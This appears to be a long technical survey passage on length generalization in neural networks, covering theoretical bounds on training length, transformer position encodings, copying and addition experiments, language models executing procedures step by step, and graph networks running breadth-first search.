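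Because the controller never receives the readings as input, He and Wu could replace the counters after training. They trained controllers to reverse strings of at most five symbols. Only 62 such strings exist. They then installed rings with 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which together give 1,062,347 readings. Every controller then reversed a string of a million symbols without error, 200,000 times the maximum training length.

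Smaller counters failed as the theory predicts. When a string has more symbols (n) than the counter has readings (L), the learned rule stays intact but the memory fails. The first L answers are right, but each later lookup returns a symbol from the wrong place, which matches the right one half the time in a random binary string. The expected score is therefore (L + (n − L)/2)/n, or 75% for 120 symbols and 60 readings. The measured scores differed from this formula by 0.27 percentage points on average.

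As with the sorting interface, the design of the memory supplies much of the algorithm. A counter that moves up and down and a lookup that returns the latest match make up most of the procedure for reversal. The lookup must also be exact. When He and Wu let lookups blend near matches, the model still fit five tasks at the training lengths, but at 500 symbols its accuracy on those that need memory fell to between 48% and 71%. Blending gives more weight to closer counter readings, so it gives the model information about distance, which is a coordinate.

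A network given a coordinate, such as the number of the current step, can still work on longer inputs if it ignores the coordinate. He and Wu gave some controllers the step number. Those trained on reversal, duplication and the stack task ignored it and were exact at 500 symbols, while those trained on arithmetic modulo 5 used it and their accuracy fell to between 29% and 67%. Short inputs were enough to tell these cases apart. When He and Wu ran the controllers on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols with step numbers from much longer inputs, 33% to 55% of answers changed for arithmetic and at most 0.05% for the other three tasks.

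### Wrong rules that fit every short example

He and Wu also trained controllers for six of the tasks on inputs of up to 3, 5, 10 or 20 symbols. All 72 runs fit their training data. In 21 of them, the training inputs were too short to contain every situation, and none of these runs passed on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols.

Training on examples that contain every situation was not always enough for a controller to learn the algorithm. In addition, sums of nine symbols are long enough to contain every situation, but controllers trained on sums of up to ten symbols learned a rule that departs from addition on longer numbers, most often in the higher bits. Controllers trained on sums of up to 20 symbols made almost no errors, adding between 99.2% and 100% of pairs of 100-bit numbers exactly.

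Spare internal states make such wrong rules possible. For example, a controller could combine a correct k-state controller with a count of the symbols read that stops at m + 1, and answer correctly until the count reaches m + 1 and incorrectly from then on. It needs (m + 2)k states and makes no mistakes on inputs of up to m symbols. In general, the more states a controller has, the longer the training inputs must be to rule out every controller of this kind.

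A wrong rule can need only a few more states than a correct one. Papazov and colleagues built a rival adding controller that matches every trace of their expert program on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. The rival has 14 states and the expert has 11. For binary multiplication, a 38-state rival matches the 32-state expert on all numbers of up to five digits.

The trained networks usually didn't learn these rivals, even when their states were large enough to represent them. Papazov and colleagues tested this in the variant that represents transitions as probabilities, using networks with two and three times as many numbers in their state as the expert has states. On each task, five of six such settings passed every test.

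Papazov and colleagues do not explain why gradient descent favours the right rule here. It may be that simple rules are easier to find by chance. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training that draws weights at random until they fit the data. A large network can represent a simple rule with many different settings of its weights, because the parts it doesn't need can take many values, so random drawing finds simple rules more often than complicated ones. This explanation may not apply here, because an 11-state controller is only slightly simpler than a 14-state one and gradient descent does not draw weights at random.

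### How long do the training inputs have to be?

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, replace gradient descent with an ideal learner that receives every binary string up to length N, with the correct yes-or-no answers, and picks the simplest rule that fits. The *length complexity* of a class of rules is the smallest N for which any two different rules in the class disagree on some string of length N or less. If N is smaller, two rules can fit equally well, and any learner may choose the wrong one. Once N reaches the length complexity, the ideal learner always chooses correctly.

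If two finite automata with c states each agree on all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols, they agree on every string. The proof starts by dividing their 2c states into two groups, those that accept and those that reject. Each round then splits groups wherever the same next symbol leads two states to different groups. After k rounds, two states are in the same group exactly when no string of up to k symbols distinguishes them. Each round that changes anything adds at least one group, and once a round changes nothing, no later round does either. There can be at most 2c groups, so at most 2c − 2 rounds change anything. If the two starting states are still in the same group after those rounds, no string of any length distinguishes them.

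An ideal learner that sees every possible sequence up to a given length, and picks the simplest rule that fits, can learn parity from sequences of up to two symbols, because parity needs only two states. Checking whether a running sum modulo 10 is zero needs ten states, and sequences of up to 18 digits are enough. Thornton and colleagues trained their networks on up to 20 digits, yet the networks learned a wrong rule in four of ten runs. They saw only a tiny share of the possible sequences, and nothing in their training ensured that they learned the simplest rule that fit.

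Several other results concern *C-RASP*, a small programming language for rules that count symbols. Researchers use it to describe what transformers can compute. In the one-layer programs that Chen and colleagues study, a string of n symbols passes if

a · (number of ones) − b · n − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in size. Strings of length O(T²), meaning at most a constant times T², are enough to identify the rule. Long strings are necessary because two thresholds can be very close. For example, the rules "more than half the symbols are ones" and "more than 51/101 of the symbols are ones" agree on every string shorter than 101 symbols. At 101 symbols, a string with 51 ones passes the first test and fails the second.

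Chen and colleagues also study a restricted kind of two-layer program. It applies K such thresholds to every prefix of the string, counts how many prefixes pass each one, and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a limit. The sufficient length for these programs is O(T^O(K)), so it can grow exponentially with K.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, allow small errors. They analyse idealised transformers with no limit on input length. Information about position either repeats with a period Δ or reaches back at most τ symbols. For one-layer transformers that compute with p bits of precision, the training length N is at most a constant times the larger of

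2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε²

Here L measures the size of the weights, s is the number of different symbols, and γ is the smallest gap between unequal attention scores. If two such transformers agree to within ε on all inputs up to length N, they agree to within a constant multiple of ε on all longer inputs. Doubling the period multiplies the formula's second term by 128.

The proof finds a short input that can stand in for each long one. If a transformer only averages its input, a million symbols that are 30% ones give the same result as ten symbols with three ones. Izzo and colleagues extend this argument to a class of two-layer transformers with unlimited precision, but the bound for this class grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

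In experiments, small transformers learned tasks such as averaging every p-th symbol. As the test inputs got longer, the error levelled off, at a value that was lower with longer training inputs and higher with larger p. A small constant error is acceptable for an average, but not for a long sum in which every digit has to be right.

For some classes of rules, no formula can give a sufficient training length. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound on this length exists exactly when a program can decide whether any two rules in the class are equivalent. A bound makes equivalence decidable because the program can compare the two rules on every string up to that length. No program can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages. So although some finite training length is enough for all grammars up to a given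 size, no program can compute a bound on that length from the size.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that there is also no computable bound on training length for general C-RASP programs with two or more layers. The result therefore also holds for transformers with at least two layers whose attention can use more precise numbers as the input grows. The proof turns equations in whole numbers, such as x · y = z, into C-RASP programs. Each program accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equations. A computable bound would limit how far one has to search for an accepted string, so a program could decide whether the equations have a solution. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can decide this for every such equation. This does not contradict the two-layer result of Chen and colleagues,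 whose programs are too restricted to encode these equations.

If a transformer computes everything with a fixed number of bits, there is a bound on the training length needed to generalize to every length. Yang and colleagues prove that a training length exponential in the transformer's size is enough, and that some rules need strings that long.

Henry and colleagues give a more detailed explanation for fixed-precision transformers without position codes, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. Such a transformer works like an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. To compare two of these transformers, they combine the two into one such automaton, which can change state at most C times, however long the input. Deleting the symbols that don't change the state leaves a string of at most C symbols that leads to the same state. Two transformers that agree on all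 strings up to length C therefore agree on every string.

One of the two formulas for C is the binomial coefficient "(rL + s) choose s", where L is the number of layers in the larger transformer, s is the number of different symbols and r depends on the precision. With two symbols and rL = 100, C is 5,151. The guarantee covers many pattern-finding tasks, such as checking whether an "a" ever comes before a "b". It does not cover parity, because a parity tracker has to keep returning to the same two states.

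Real training sets contain only a sample of the possible strings, and Henry and colleagues show that using longer examples can help far more than adding examples. In their worst case, each random symbol changes the state with probability 1/s, and a string is informative only if it causes at least C changes. With two symbols (s = 2) and C = 15, only one in 32,768 strings of length 15 is informative. At length 30, 57% are, so doubling the length yields as many informative strings as collecting about 19,000 times as many strings of length 15. Once most strings are informative, extra length helps little and the number of examples matters again. Their experiments support these predictions.

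Yang and colleagues point to a similar pattern in earlier experiments by Nogueira and colleagues with transformers of 50 million to 3 billion weights. After training on 15-digit addition, none of the models could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit addition did lead to success with 60-digit numbers, and beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

He and Wu's controllers belong to a class without a computable bound. With unlimited counters, they can compute anything that a Turing machine with several tapes can compute in one step per input symbol, and no program can decide whether two such machines are equivalent. So although N_teach exists for controllers of any given size, no general formula can give its value. This undecidability also limits what finite tests can prove about a trained controller. But these results concern the hardest rules in each class, and a rule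 such as addition can be much easier to learn.

### Algorithms that do and do not meet the condition

The table sorts types of algorithm by whether each step depends on finitely many kinds of situation. An algorithm that meets this condition has a rule that works for inputs of every length, but training may fail to find it.

| Type of algorithm | What each step depends on | Does it meet the condition? |
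|---|---|---|
| Tracking a finite state: parity, a running sum modulo 10 | The current state and the next symbol | Yes |
| Addition and schoolbook multiplication with a store the controller can write to | The symbol read, at most a few remembered digits and the stage of the procedure | Yes |
| Running a program from a table of rules | The symbol read and the stage of the search through the table | Yes |
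| Bubble sort, insertion sort and quick sort | A few comparisons and, for quick sort, the previous instruction and the current function | Yes, if the controller sees only a few positions at a time |
| Reversing, copying and using a stack | The symbol read, the symbol retrieved and whether the answer has begun | Yes, if the controller retrieves symbols without reading their position numbers |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with nested brackets | The partial result at the current level and the one retrieved from the level above | Yes, with a stack of unlimited depth |
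| Sorting k kinds of symbol by counting them | Whether the output position matches each of k − 1 stored counts | Yes for a fixed k, with a counter for each boundary |
| Multiplication with one digit of the answer at every step and no time for intermediate work | All pairs of digits that contribute to that place, and a carry that grows with the input | No known procedure does |
| Keeping a total, a distance or an average as one number inside the network | A value that keeps growing or needs ever finer precision | No, though approximate answers may carry over |
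| Any method that chooses actions by position number, step count or input length | A coordinate | No |

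## Why do transformers usually fail a few times beyond their training length?

Attention compares symbols by content and ignores their order, so most transformers also receive a code for position, such as a position number or a distance. On longer inputs, this code takes values outside the range covered in training. Longer inputs also spread attention over more symbols. Even when these problems are reduced, a transformer often learns a separate method for each length instead of one rule for all lengths.

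### How a transformer knows where a symbol stands

Each position i has a *query* q_i, a *key* k_i and a *value* v_i, which are lists of numbers that the network computes from the symbol there. To update position i, attention scores every position j by the dot product q_i · k_j, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. If two earlier symbols swap places, their keys and values move with them, so the average stays the same. A network in which each position attends only to earlier ones can still get some information about order, and a few designs rely on this alone, but most add a position code.

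An *absolute* encoding adds a different list of numbers to a symbol's code at each position, so every position beyond the training length gives the model a code it was not trained on, as in He and Wu's test on string reversal.

A *relative* encoding uses the distance between two positions instead. For example, ALiBi subtracts a penalty of m · (i − j) from the score, where m is a fixed number for each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel). A neighbouring symbol then gets the same penalty at position 10 as at position 10,000. But a symbol farther away than any in training gets a larger penalty than any in training, so the network may be unable to attend to it.

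The *rotary* encoding, RoPE, is common in current language models. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and draws each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then turns the arrow by an angle θ for every position from the start of the input. For one pair, the score is

|q| · |k| · cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

where φ is the angle between the two arrows before turning. The score depends on the positions only through the distance i − j. Different pairs turn at different speeds. In the original design, the fastest turns 57 degrees per position and the slowest about 0.006 degrees.

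Fast pairs turn through the full circle many times in training, so longer inputs produce no new angles for them, but a near symbol and a far one can have the same angle. Slow pairs have different angles for near and far symbols, but longer inputs turn them to angles that did not occur in training. Over a training length of 2,000 symbols, the slowest pair turns about 11 degrees, and the cosine of a perfect match hardly changes. At a distance of 20,000 symbols, the pair has turned about 115 degrees and the cosine is negative, so a match that always raised the score in training now lowers it.

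### Attention spreads thin

Suppose the right symbol scores g points higher than each of the other n − 1 symbols, which all score the same. Its weight is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With a lead of g = 6, the right symbol gets 91% of the attention weight among 40 symbols, 50% among 400 and 9% among 4,000. To keep 91% at 4,000 symbols, the lead would have to grow to about 10.6. In general, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but the parameters that produce the scores are fixed after training. Some designs therefore multiply all scores by a factor that increases with input length.

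This affects every kind of position code, but the harm depends on how the network finds the right symbol. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two puzzles. In the number puzzle, the network reads the last symbol and steps back that many places, then does the same with each number it lands on until it reaches a letter. In the sequence C A 2 1, one step back leads to the 2, and two more lead to the answer, C. In the letter puzzle, the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair. In D7 BD AB, the path runs from AB to BD to D7.

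The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with rotary encoding on each puzzle, with up to four hops. To see how each head worked, they shuffled the symbols. A *positional* head keeps attending to the same places, while a *symbolic* head follows the symbols to their new places. The number puzzle required both kinds of head, and the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones. The researchers then lengthened the inputs by adding symbols before the part that contains the answer. The letter network stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 symbols, 53 times its training length, while the number network barely worked beyond its training length.

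Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified head that uses one rotation angle. A positional head has to give one distance a higher score than all others. Each distance corresponds to a direction on a circle, and among n directions at least two must lie within 360/n degrees of each other. If a perfect match scores 1, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores can therefore be at most about 2π²/n². This limit is 0.077 for 16 symbols and 0.000027 for 850.

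A symbolic head can give eight letters directions 45 degrees apart and use a pair that turns slowly enough to leave these directions almost unchanged. The trained letter network used an average angle of about 0.15 degrees per position in its second layer. With that angle alone, a wrong letter could match perfectly at a distance of about 290 positions. The network still worked at 850 symbols, so it must have used more than the simplified head does.

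The factor of 53 is not comparable to the extrapolation ratios for addition or sorting, because the added symbols were filler that the network could ignore and the number of hops did not increase. The test shows that the letter network tolerates filler, but it does not show whether the network can carry out a longer computation.

Large language models show the same contrast. The researchers gave GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 single-hop puzzles and had them answer without written reasoning. At 100 symbols, all three got more than 65% of the letter puzzles right but less than 10% of the number puzzles.

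### Copying a long row of the same letter

Finding symbols by content fails when the content repeats. To copy a random string, a transformer can search the original for the last few letters it wrote, then write the letter that follows them. In a string of 300 b's, every place looks the same, so the transformer cannot use this method to determine when to stop. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3.5 this string to copy, and it wrote 79,984 characters.

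Rotary encoding and ALiBi help little here because they change only the attention weights. If all the b's have the same value, any weighted average of them is that same value. The network can still get some information from how much weight goes to other symbols, such as the start marker, but this signal is weak in a long string.

Rounding can erase the signal. In bfloat16, a number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A network that adds up identical contributions one at a time in such a format eventually reaches a total that no longer changes. Guo and colleagues prove that from then on, another b doesn't change the next prediction, so a transformer that correctly writes the last b keeps writing b's. The proof covers transformers without position codes and one way of computing ALiBi, but not rotary encoding. In experiments, transformers with rotary encoding also failed on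 long rows of one letter.

The remedy is to rotate the values instead of the queries and keys. In the first layer, each position attends to the nearest marker before it, which is at the start of either the original or the copy. The value it retrieves is rotated by an angle that depends on the distance to the marker. Four heads do this, with rotations that complete a full turn every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions respectively, so their angles give the remainders of the distance after division by those four numbers.

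At a distance of 1,234 the remainders are 4, 2, 2 and 12. As with the rings in He and Wu's counters, no two of the periods share a factor, so the same four remainders recur only after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions, at a distance of 6,239. To write the next letter, the second layer searches the original for the position whose remainders are one step ahead of the current ones. The end marker also has remainders, so the network uses the same search to determine when to stop.

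Guo and colleagues trained this two-layer network on strings of up to 2,000 letters, and it copied every test string up to that length. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, it copied 98.0% of random strings and 99.8% of single-letter strings without error, including the end marker. Just past 5,005 letters, accuracy on random strings collapsed with all three seeds, because position 5,006 has the same remainders as position 1. The collapse is good evidence that the network learned to use the remainders. It also limits extrapolation to only 2.5 times the training length, a limit the designer set in advance.

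Larger networks with six layers and standard position codes averaged below 26% on single-letter strings even near the training limit. Another network kept the two layers and four periods but rotated the queries and keys instead of the values. At 2,000 letters, it got no string completely right. On single-letter strings, it predicted every letter correctly but then missed the end.

### Addition with labelled digits

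Addition poses a similar problem because the network has to find the two digits in each column. In 2024 and 2025, three groups extended transformer addition to longer numbers by giving the network extra information.

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a network to add numbers of up to 40 digits, and it then added 100-digit numbers, 2.5 times as long. They put a marker in front of each digit to show its place value, using the same marker for a given column in both numbers and the answer. The network wrote the lowest digit of the answer first, so each carry was available when needed. In training, they also drew position numbers at random from a large range, so that the network had already seen large ones before testing. Success depended heavily on the random seed and the order of the training data.

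Cho and colleagues (2024) put the same information into the position codes, in a method called *position coupling*. All digits in the same column, including the answer's digit, share one position number. In training, the numbering starts at a random value, which again exposes the network to large position numbers. A transformer trained on numbers of up to 30 digits added 200-digit numbers, 6.7 times the maximum training length.

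Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to write out the steps of a Turing machine, copying the whole tape at each step with a small change near the head. Each step is therefore almost all copying, and the text contains the machine's state. The network was trained on 50-digit addition and extended to 100 digits, twice the training length. They used the same format for other tasks, including multiplication by a short number, so the method is more general than labelling columns.

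Papazov and colleagues summarise these results as ratios between 2 and 7 at an exact-match score above 95%, with accuracy falling quickly on longer inputs. The column labels give the transformer much of the help that aligned digits gave the LSTM of 2015, but that LSTM reached a far higher ratio. Lining up the columns therefore solves only part of the problem, because the transformer still has to find the right column among all the others at every step, using codes it was trained on only up to some limit.

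### The RASP-L conjecture

Column labels help with addition but seem unnecessary for some other tasks. Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023 that builds on RASP, a small programming language by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav whose instructions correspond to a transformer's operations. One instruction selects earlier positions that meet a condition, as attention does, and another applies the same function at every position. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out instructions that a transformer can carry out in principle but has trouble learning, especially most arithmetic with position numbers.

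According to the conjecture, a transformer tends to extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out simpler shortcuts. A short program can copy a string in which no symbol repeats by finding the symbol just written and outputting the one after it. No short program exists for copying strings with repeats, computing parity or doing ordinary addition. In experiments, transformers extended the first task to longer inputs but failed to extend the other three.

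The conjecture also suggested how to change a task. Adding place markers lets a network find matching digits by content, and putting the lowest digit first means it does not have to look ahead for carries. Both changes shorten the program for addition, and both improved results on longer numbers.

The conjecture did not define how short a program must be or how often "tends to" should hold, and someone might always find a shorter program for a task that seems to lack one. Xinting Huang and colleagues replaced it with a theorem in 2025. They consider an ideal learner that picks the simplest transformer, by a certain measure, of all those that fit the training data. If the task has a program in C-RASP, the counting language, with some added instructions for nearby positions and repeating patterns, this learner is right at every length once the training inputs are long enough. Parity and copying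 arbitrary strings have no such program.

Guo and colleagues' network does not contradict this, because it copies arbitrary strings only up to a limit set by its periods. Huang and colleagues' result, like the later theorems on training length, describes an ideal learner. It explains which tasks such a learner can do, but does not guarantee that gradient descent will succeed on them.

### A separate solution for each length

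Parity is the simplest case of keeping a running sum modulo m. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) tested transformers and recurrent networks on this task in over 200,000 training runs, using nine values of m from 2 to 100. The networks were trained on sequences of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers, then tested on sequences twice as long.

They used three kinds of training data. The first had only the final sum. The second had all the running totals, which the network wrote after reading the whole sequence. In the third, the network wrote the running total right after each number. The table shows accuracy at twice the training length, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

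| Network | Final sum only | Totals after the whole sequence | Total after each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| LSTM | from 0 to 1, depending on the setting | at most 0.18 | about 1 in most settings |
| Recurrent network with a multiplicative update | from 0 to 1, depending on the setting | near 0 | about 1 |

The near-zero scores in the first column mostly reflect a failure to learn the task, because with only final sums to learn from, the transformer failed even at the training lengths, except for the shortest sequences and smallest moduli. The second column is stronger evidence of failure beyond the training length. With written totals, the transformer learned sums modulo 5 on sequences of up to 20 numbers from about 1,700 examples, but did no better than guessing on sequences of 40.

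The recurrent networks also failed when they had to output the totals at the end, because their fixed-size state could not hold the whole sequence. When they output each total immediately, they only had to store the current one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether a network uses one method for all lengths by counting the training examples it needs. They trained separate networks for each length, added up the examples these networks needed, and divided the total by the number that a single network needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that training at one length helps with others.

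The transformer with written totals scored 0.28, meaning that learning all lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning each one separately, as if the solutions interfered with each other. The recurrent networks scored far above 1, both with final sums only and with a total after each number. Across the experiments, networks with high scores also worked on longer sequences, while those with scores of 1 or less did not.

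The researchers call the missing tendency an "induction bias", after the step in a mathematical proof that leads from one case to the next. A recurrent network has to update its state with each new number immediately, because it cannot access earlier numbers again. A transformer can access all the numbers at every step, so it does not have to learn a reusable update. Repeating a single layer restores some of the pressure to learn one, which may be why it helped with the coloured balls.

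### Training for too long

The duration of training also matters. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million weights to predict text in stretches of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). During training, they tested the networks on texts two to four times as long, with tasks such as finding a fact in a long document.

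One network was trained with *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Its score on long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without weight decay, the score peaked 55% higher, at about 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training. The networks seem to adapt more and more closely to the one length they are trained on.

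Vasylenko and colleagues slowed this decline by moving dropout, the random zeroing of values in training. Transformers usually apply dropout just before a step that rescales each list of numbers to a standard overall magnitude. Dropout changes the list's magnitude, so the rescaling weakens the remaining signal in training but not in use. Applying dropout after the rescaling avoids this mismatch. The researchers also developed a version of dropout that keeps the spread of the values nearly the same, which improved the results further.

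They then trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, further on texts of about 4,000 tokens, using dropout. Afterwards, the model could find a planted sentence without error in texts 64 times as long. Besides using dropout, the researchers limited the layers with rotary encoding to the most recent 4,000 tokens, so distances in these layers never fell outside the training range. Other layers, which had no position codes, could attend to the entire text.

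Like the letter puzzle, this test requires finding something among filler. Nobody has shown that the same recipe helps models handle longer inputs in addition or state tracking, where every symbol matters. Mamba-2, a state space model, also improved with dropout, which suggests that overfitting to the training length is not specific to attention.

### Language models that receive the procedure

A large language model can read the rules of a procedure in its prompt and then follow them, whereas a small network trained on short inputs has to discover the rule. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* that when the rules are in the prompt, failures come from carrying out the steps, not from lack of access to the rule. This kind of test has no extrapolation ratio, because the model has seen an enormous amount of text and nobody knows the length of the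 longest similar procedure in it. Researchers can instead measure the number of steps before the first mistake.

*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) gave four models the rule tables of 116 random Turing machines. The machines had two to eight states and stopped after 8 to 128 steps. In each turn the model carried out one step, explained its work and wrote out the new tape, and the run ended as soon as a tape was wrong.

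Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 steps. On machines that run for at least 60 steps, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed the first 60 without a mistake less than a quarter of the time. At a constant error rate, that would mean a mistake in at least 2.3% of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 each completed at least one run of 128 steps, but GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed none. All four models ran with the seed and the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) set to zero and all other settings at their defaults. Stronger models have come out since, so these numbers are not an upper limit for language models.

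Written reasoning greatly increases the number of steps a model can carry out. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn without it, while R1, the reasoning version of the model, completed more than 100. GPT-5 with reasoning exceeded 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. These 2025 models got much further than newer models did with Turing machines, but the tasks are too different to compare directly, since adding a number from a list is simpler than finding a rule and editing a tape.

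Panda and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on lists of arithmetic steps. On average, the models got 63% of final answers right for lists of 5 steps and 20% for lists of 95. Many of the models were small, which lowers the average. Accuracy also dropped by about 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the latest.

Models do better if ordinary software handles the arithmetic. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code. This took 196 calls to software tools, with the model carrying four 32-bit numbers from each call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, although some of these were development runs that the researchers had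 stopped.

In this experiment, success collapsed when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input. Lima and colleagues also found that models did better with the full history of a run than with only the rules and the current tape, even though the current tape contains everything needed for the next step. Small networks, by contrast, generalised better when they could not see earlier steps. Lima and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier explanations make a correct next step more likely, but they do not say how. The explanations may serve as worked examples, which a small network does not need once it has learned the rule in its weights.

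The number of steps also differs greatly. The adding controller of Papazov and colleagues correctly performs about 50 million consecutive steps on a single 5,000-digit sum. It can only add, whereas the language models were following procedures they had just read.

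## How well do networks trained on small graphs run on much larger ones?

A graph network applies its learned step at every node at once. This suits breadth-first search, which follows the same rule for every node in every round. The search starts at a source node and, in each round, reaches all the unreached neighbours of the nodes it has already reached. In a graph with edges A–B, A–C, B–D and D–E, a search from A reaches B and C in the first round, D in the second and E in the third. A network that learns this rule on 16 nodes could therefore search a graph of any size by running for more rounds.

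### Training on hints

In neural algorithmic reasoning, the training traces usually record the algorithm's state, called a *hint*, after every step. For breadth-first search, the hint is the set of nodes reached so far.

A *processor* updates every node's list of numbers once per step, and a decoder reads predictions from the lists. To update node v, the processor computes

m_v = the combined messages M(z_u, z_v, e_uv) from all neighbours u

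new z_v = U(z_v, m_v)

Here z_v is the list at node v, e_uv describes the edge between u and v, and M and U are learned functions. The processor can combine messages by adding them, averaging them or taking the largest value in each position. The training loss is the sum of the errors in the final output and in the hints at every step. In most tests, the processor runs for as many steps as the original algorithm takes on the same graph, so the network doesn't have to determine when to stop.

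The 2022 CLRS benchmark covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. It represents every problem, including sorting, as a graph and lets every node exchange messages with every other. Training graphs have up to 16 nodes and the standard test graphs have 64.

*SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to graphs of 1,600 nodes, 100 times the largest training size. The 10,000 training graphs have 4 to 16 nodes and random edges. Messages travel only along the graph's own edges, which makes such large graphs practical. The six tasks are breadth-first search, depth-first search, and finding shortest paths, spanning trees, the distance from a source to the farthest node, and maximal independent sets (sets of nodes with no edges between them, to which no other node can be added).

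The benchmark's own networks did poorly on exact match, which counts a graph as correct only if every node is right. In breadth-first search on graphs of 1,600 nodes, a network called PGN, trained with hints, chose the right parent for 98.5% of nodes but didn't get any graph entirely right. Another network, GIN, got 98.0% of nodes right without hints and 86.5% with them.

### Nodes, depth and degree

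A graph with many nodes is not necessarily a hard test. The number of search rounds depends on the graph's *depth*, the distance from the source to the farthest node. The number of messages a node has to combine depends on its *degree*, the number of neighbours it has. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, measured all three for several kinds of graph:

| Kind of graph | Nodes | Average depth | Average degree |
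|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 16 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Random edges | 800 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Neighbouring points in a plane (Delaunay) | 800 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Maze | 1,024 | 402.9 | 2.0 |
| Chain of 64 cliques | 1,024 | 76.6 | 15.2 |

A clique is a group of nodes that all have edges to one another. Each clique in the chain has 16 nodes, and two random edges join it to the next.

Increasing the random graphs from 16 to 800 nodes, a factor of 50, adds fewer than two rounds of search. This may explain a large gap in the results of Minder and colleagues. Without hints, PGN got 98.9% of nodes right in breadth-first search on random graphs with 1,600 nodes, where the search takes about four rounds. On Delaunay graphs of the same size, and with the same ratio of test to training nodes, the search takes about 22 rounds and PGN got only 40.3% right.

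### More steps and overthinking

Running a network for longer on harder problems is an older idea. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on easy problems, including small mazes, and ran them for more iterations on harder ones. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues gave the name *overthinking* to a common failure in which a network gets worse as it runs for more iterations than it did in training.

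They proposed two remedies. The first is to give the network the original problem again at every iteration, so that the problem is always available. The second is a *progressive loss*, which trains the network to make progress from the state it reached after a random number of iterations. This was meant to discourage behavior that depends on the iteration number.

### A premature flood

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested breadth-first search on graphs that are both deep and dense. Their network has about 200,000 weights and updates a hidden state at each node with a gated recurrent unit. At every step, a node receives the average of its neighbours' states, the network's own record of which nodes it has marked as reached, and the node's degree divided by 8. The degree is a common input for graph networks, although breadth-first search does not need it.

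The researchers trained the network on 6,000 random graphs of up to 16 nodes, using 23 different seeds. All 23 networks were perfect on mazes about 400 steps deep. On the longest chains of cliques, 17 were perfect and six marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them, an error the researchers call a *premature flood*. The same six networks reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs.

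One of them, seed 13, searched a chain of 64 cliques correctly for 15 steps. At step 16 it marked some nodes too early, and by step 17 it had marked every node in the graph, including nodes dozens of steps away. The other five networks typically began to flood between step 4 and step 42.

A flood leaves the final set of reached nodes correct, because the search would eventually have reached them all. But it can make the search tree wrong, because a node's parent is a neighbour that the search reached one step earlier. A test that checked only the final set would miss this error.

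The hints failed to prevent floods because the training graphs were shallow. About 99% were at most five steps deep, and none was deeper than eight. Only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes were still unreached after step 5. From then on, the right answer was nearly always "reached", so training did not penalize a hidden state that slowly moved towards that answer.

### Two routes to a flood

Several changes to the trained networks showed that the first kind of flood comes from error building up in the hidden state. Resetting the hidden state to zero every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five of the six networks. The sixth flooded too soon for the reset to help.

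High degree sets it off. In training, 99% of nodes had a degree of 11 or less and only one had 15, but every node in the chains of 16-node cliques has at least 15. The six networks were perfect on equally long chains of 4-node and 8-node cliques, so depth alone was not the cause. When the researchers gave every node the same false degree, higher values brought the flood forward. Seed 13 typically flooded at these steps:

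| Degree given to every node | First step of the flood |
|---|---|
| About 13 | 48 |
| About 15 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 24 | 2 |

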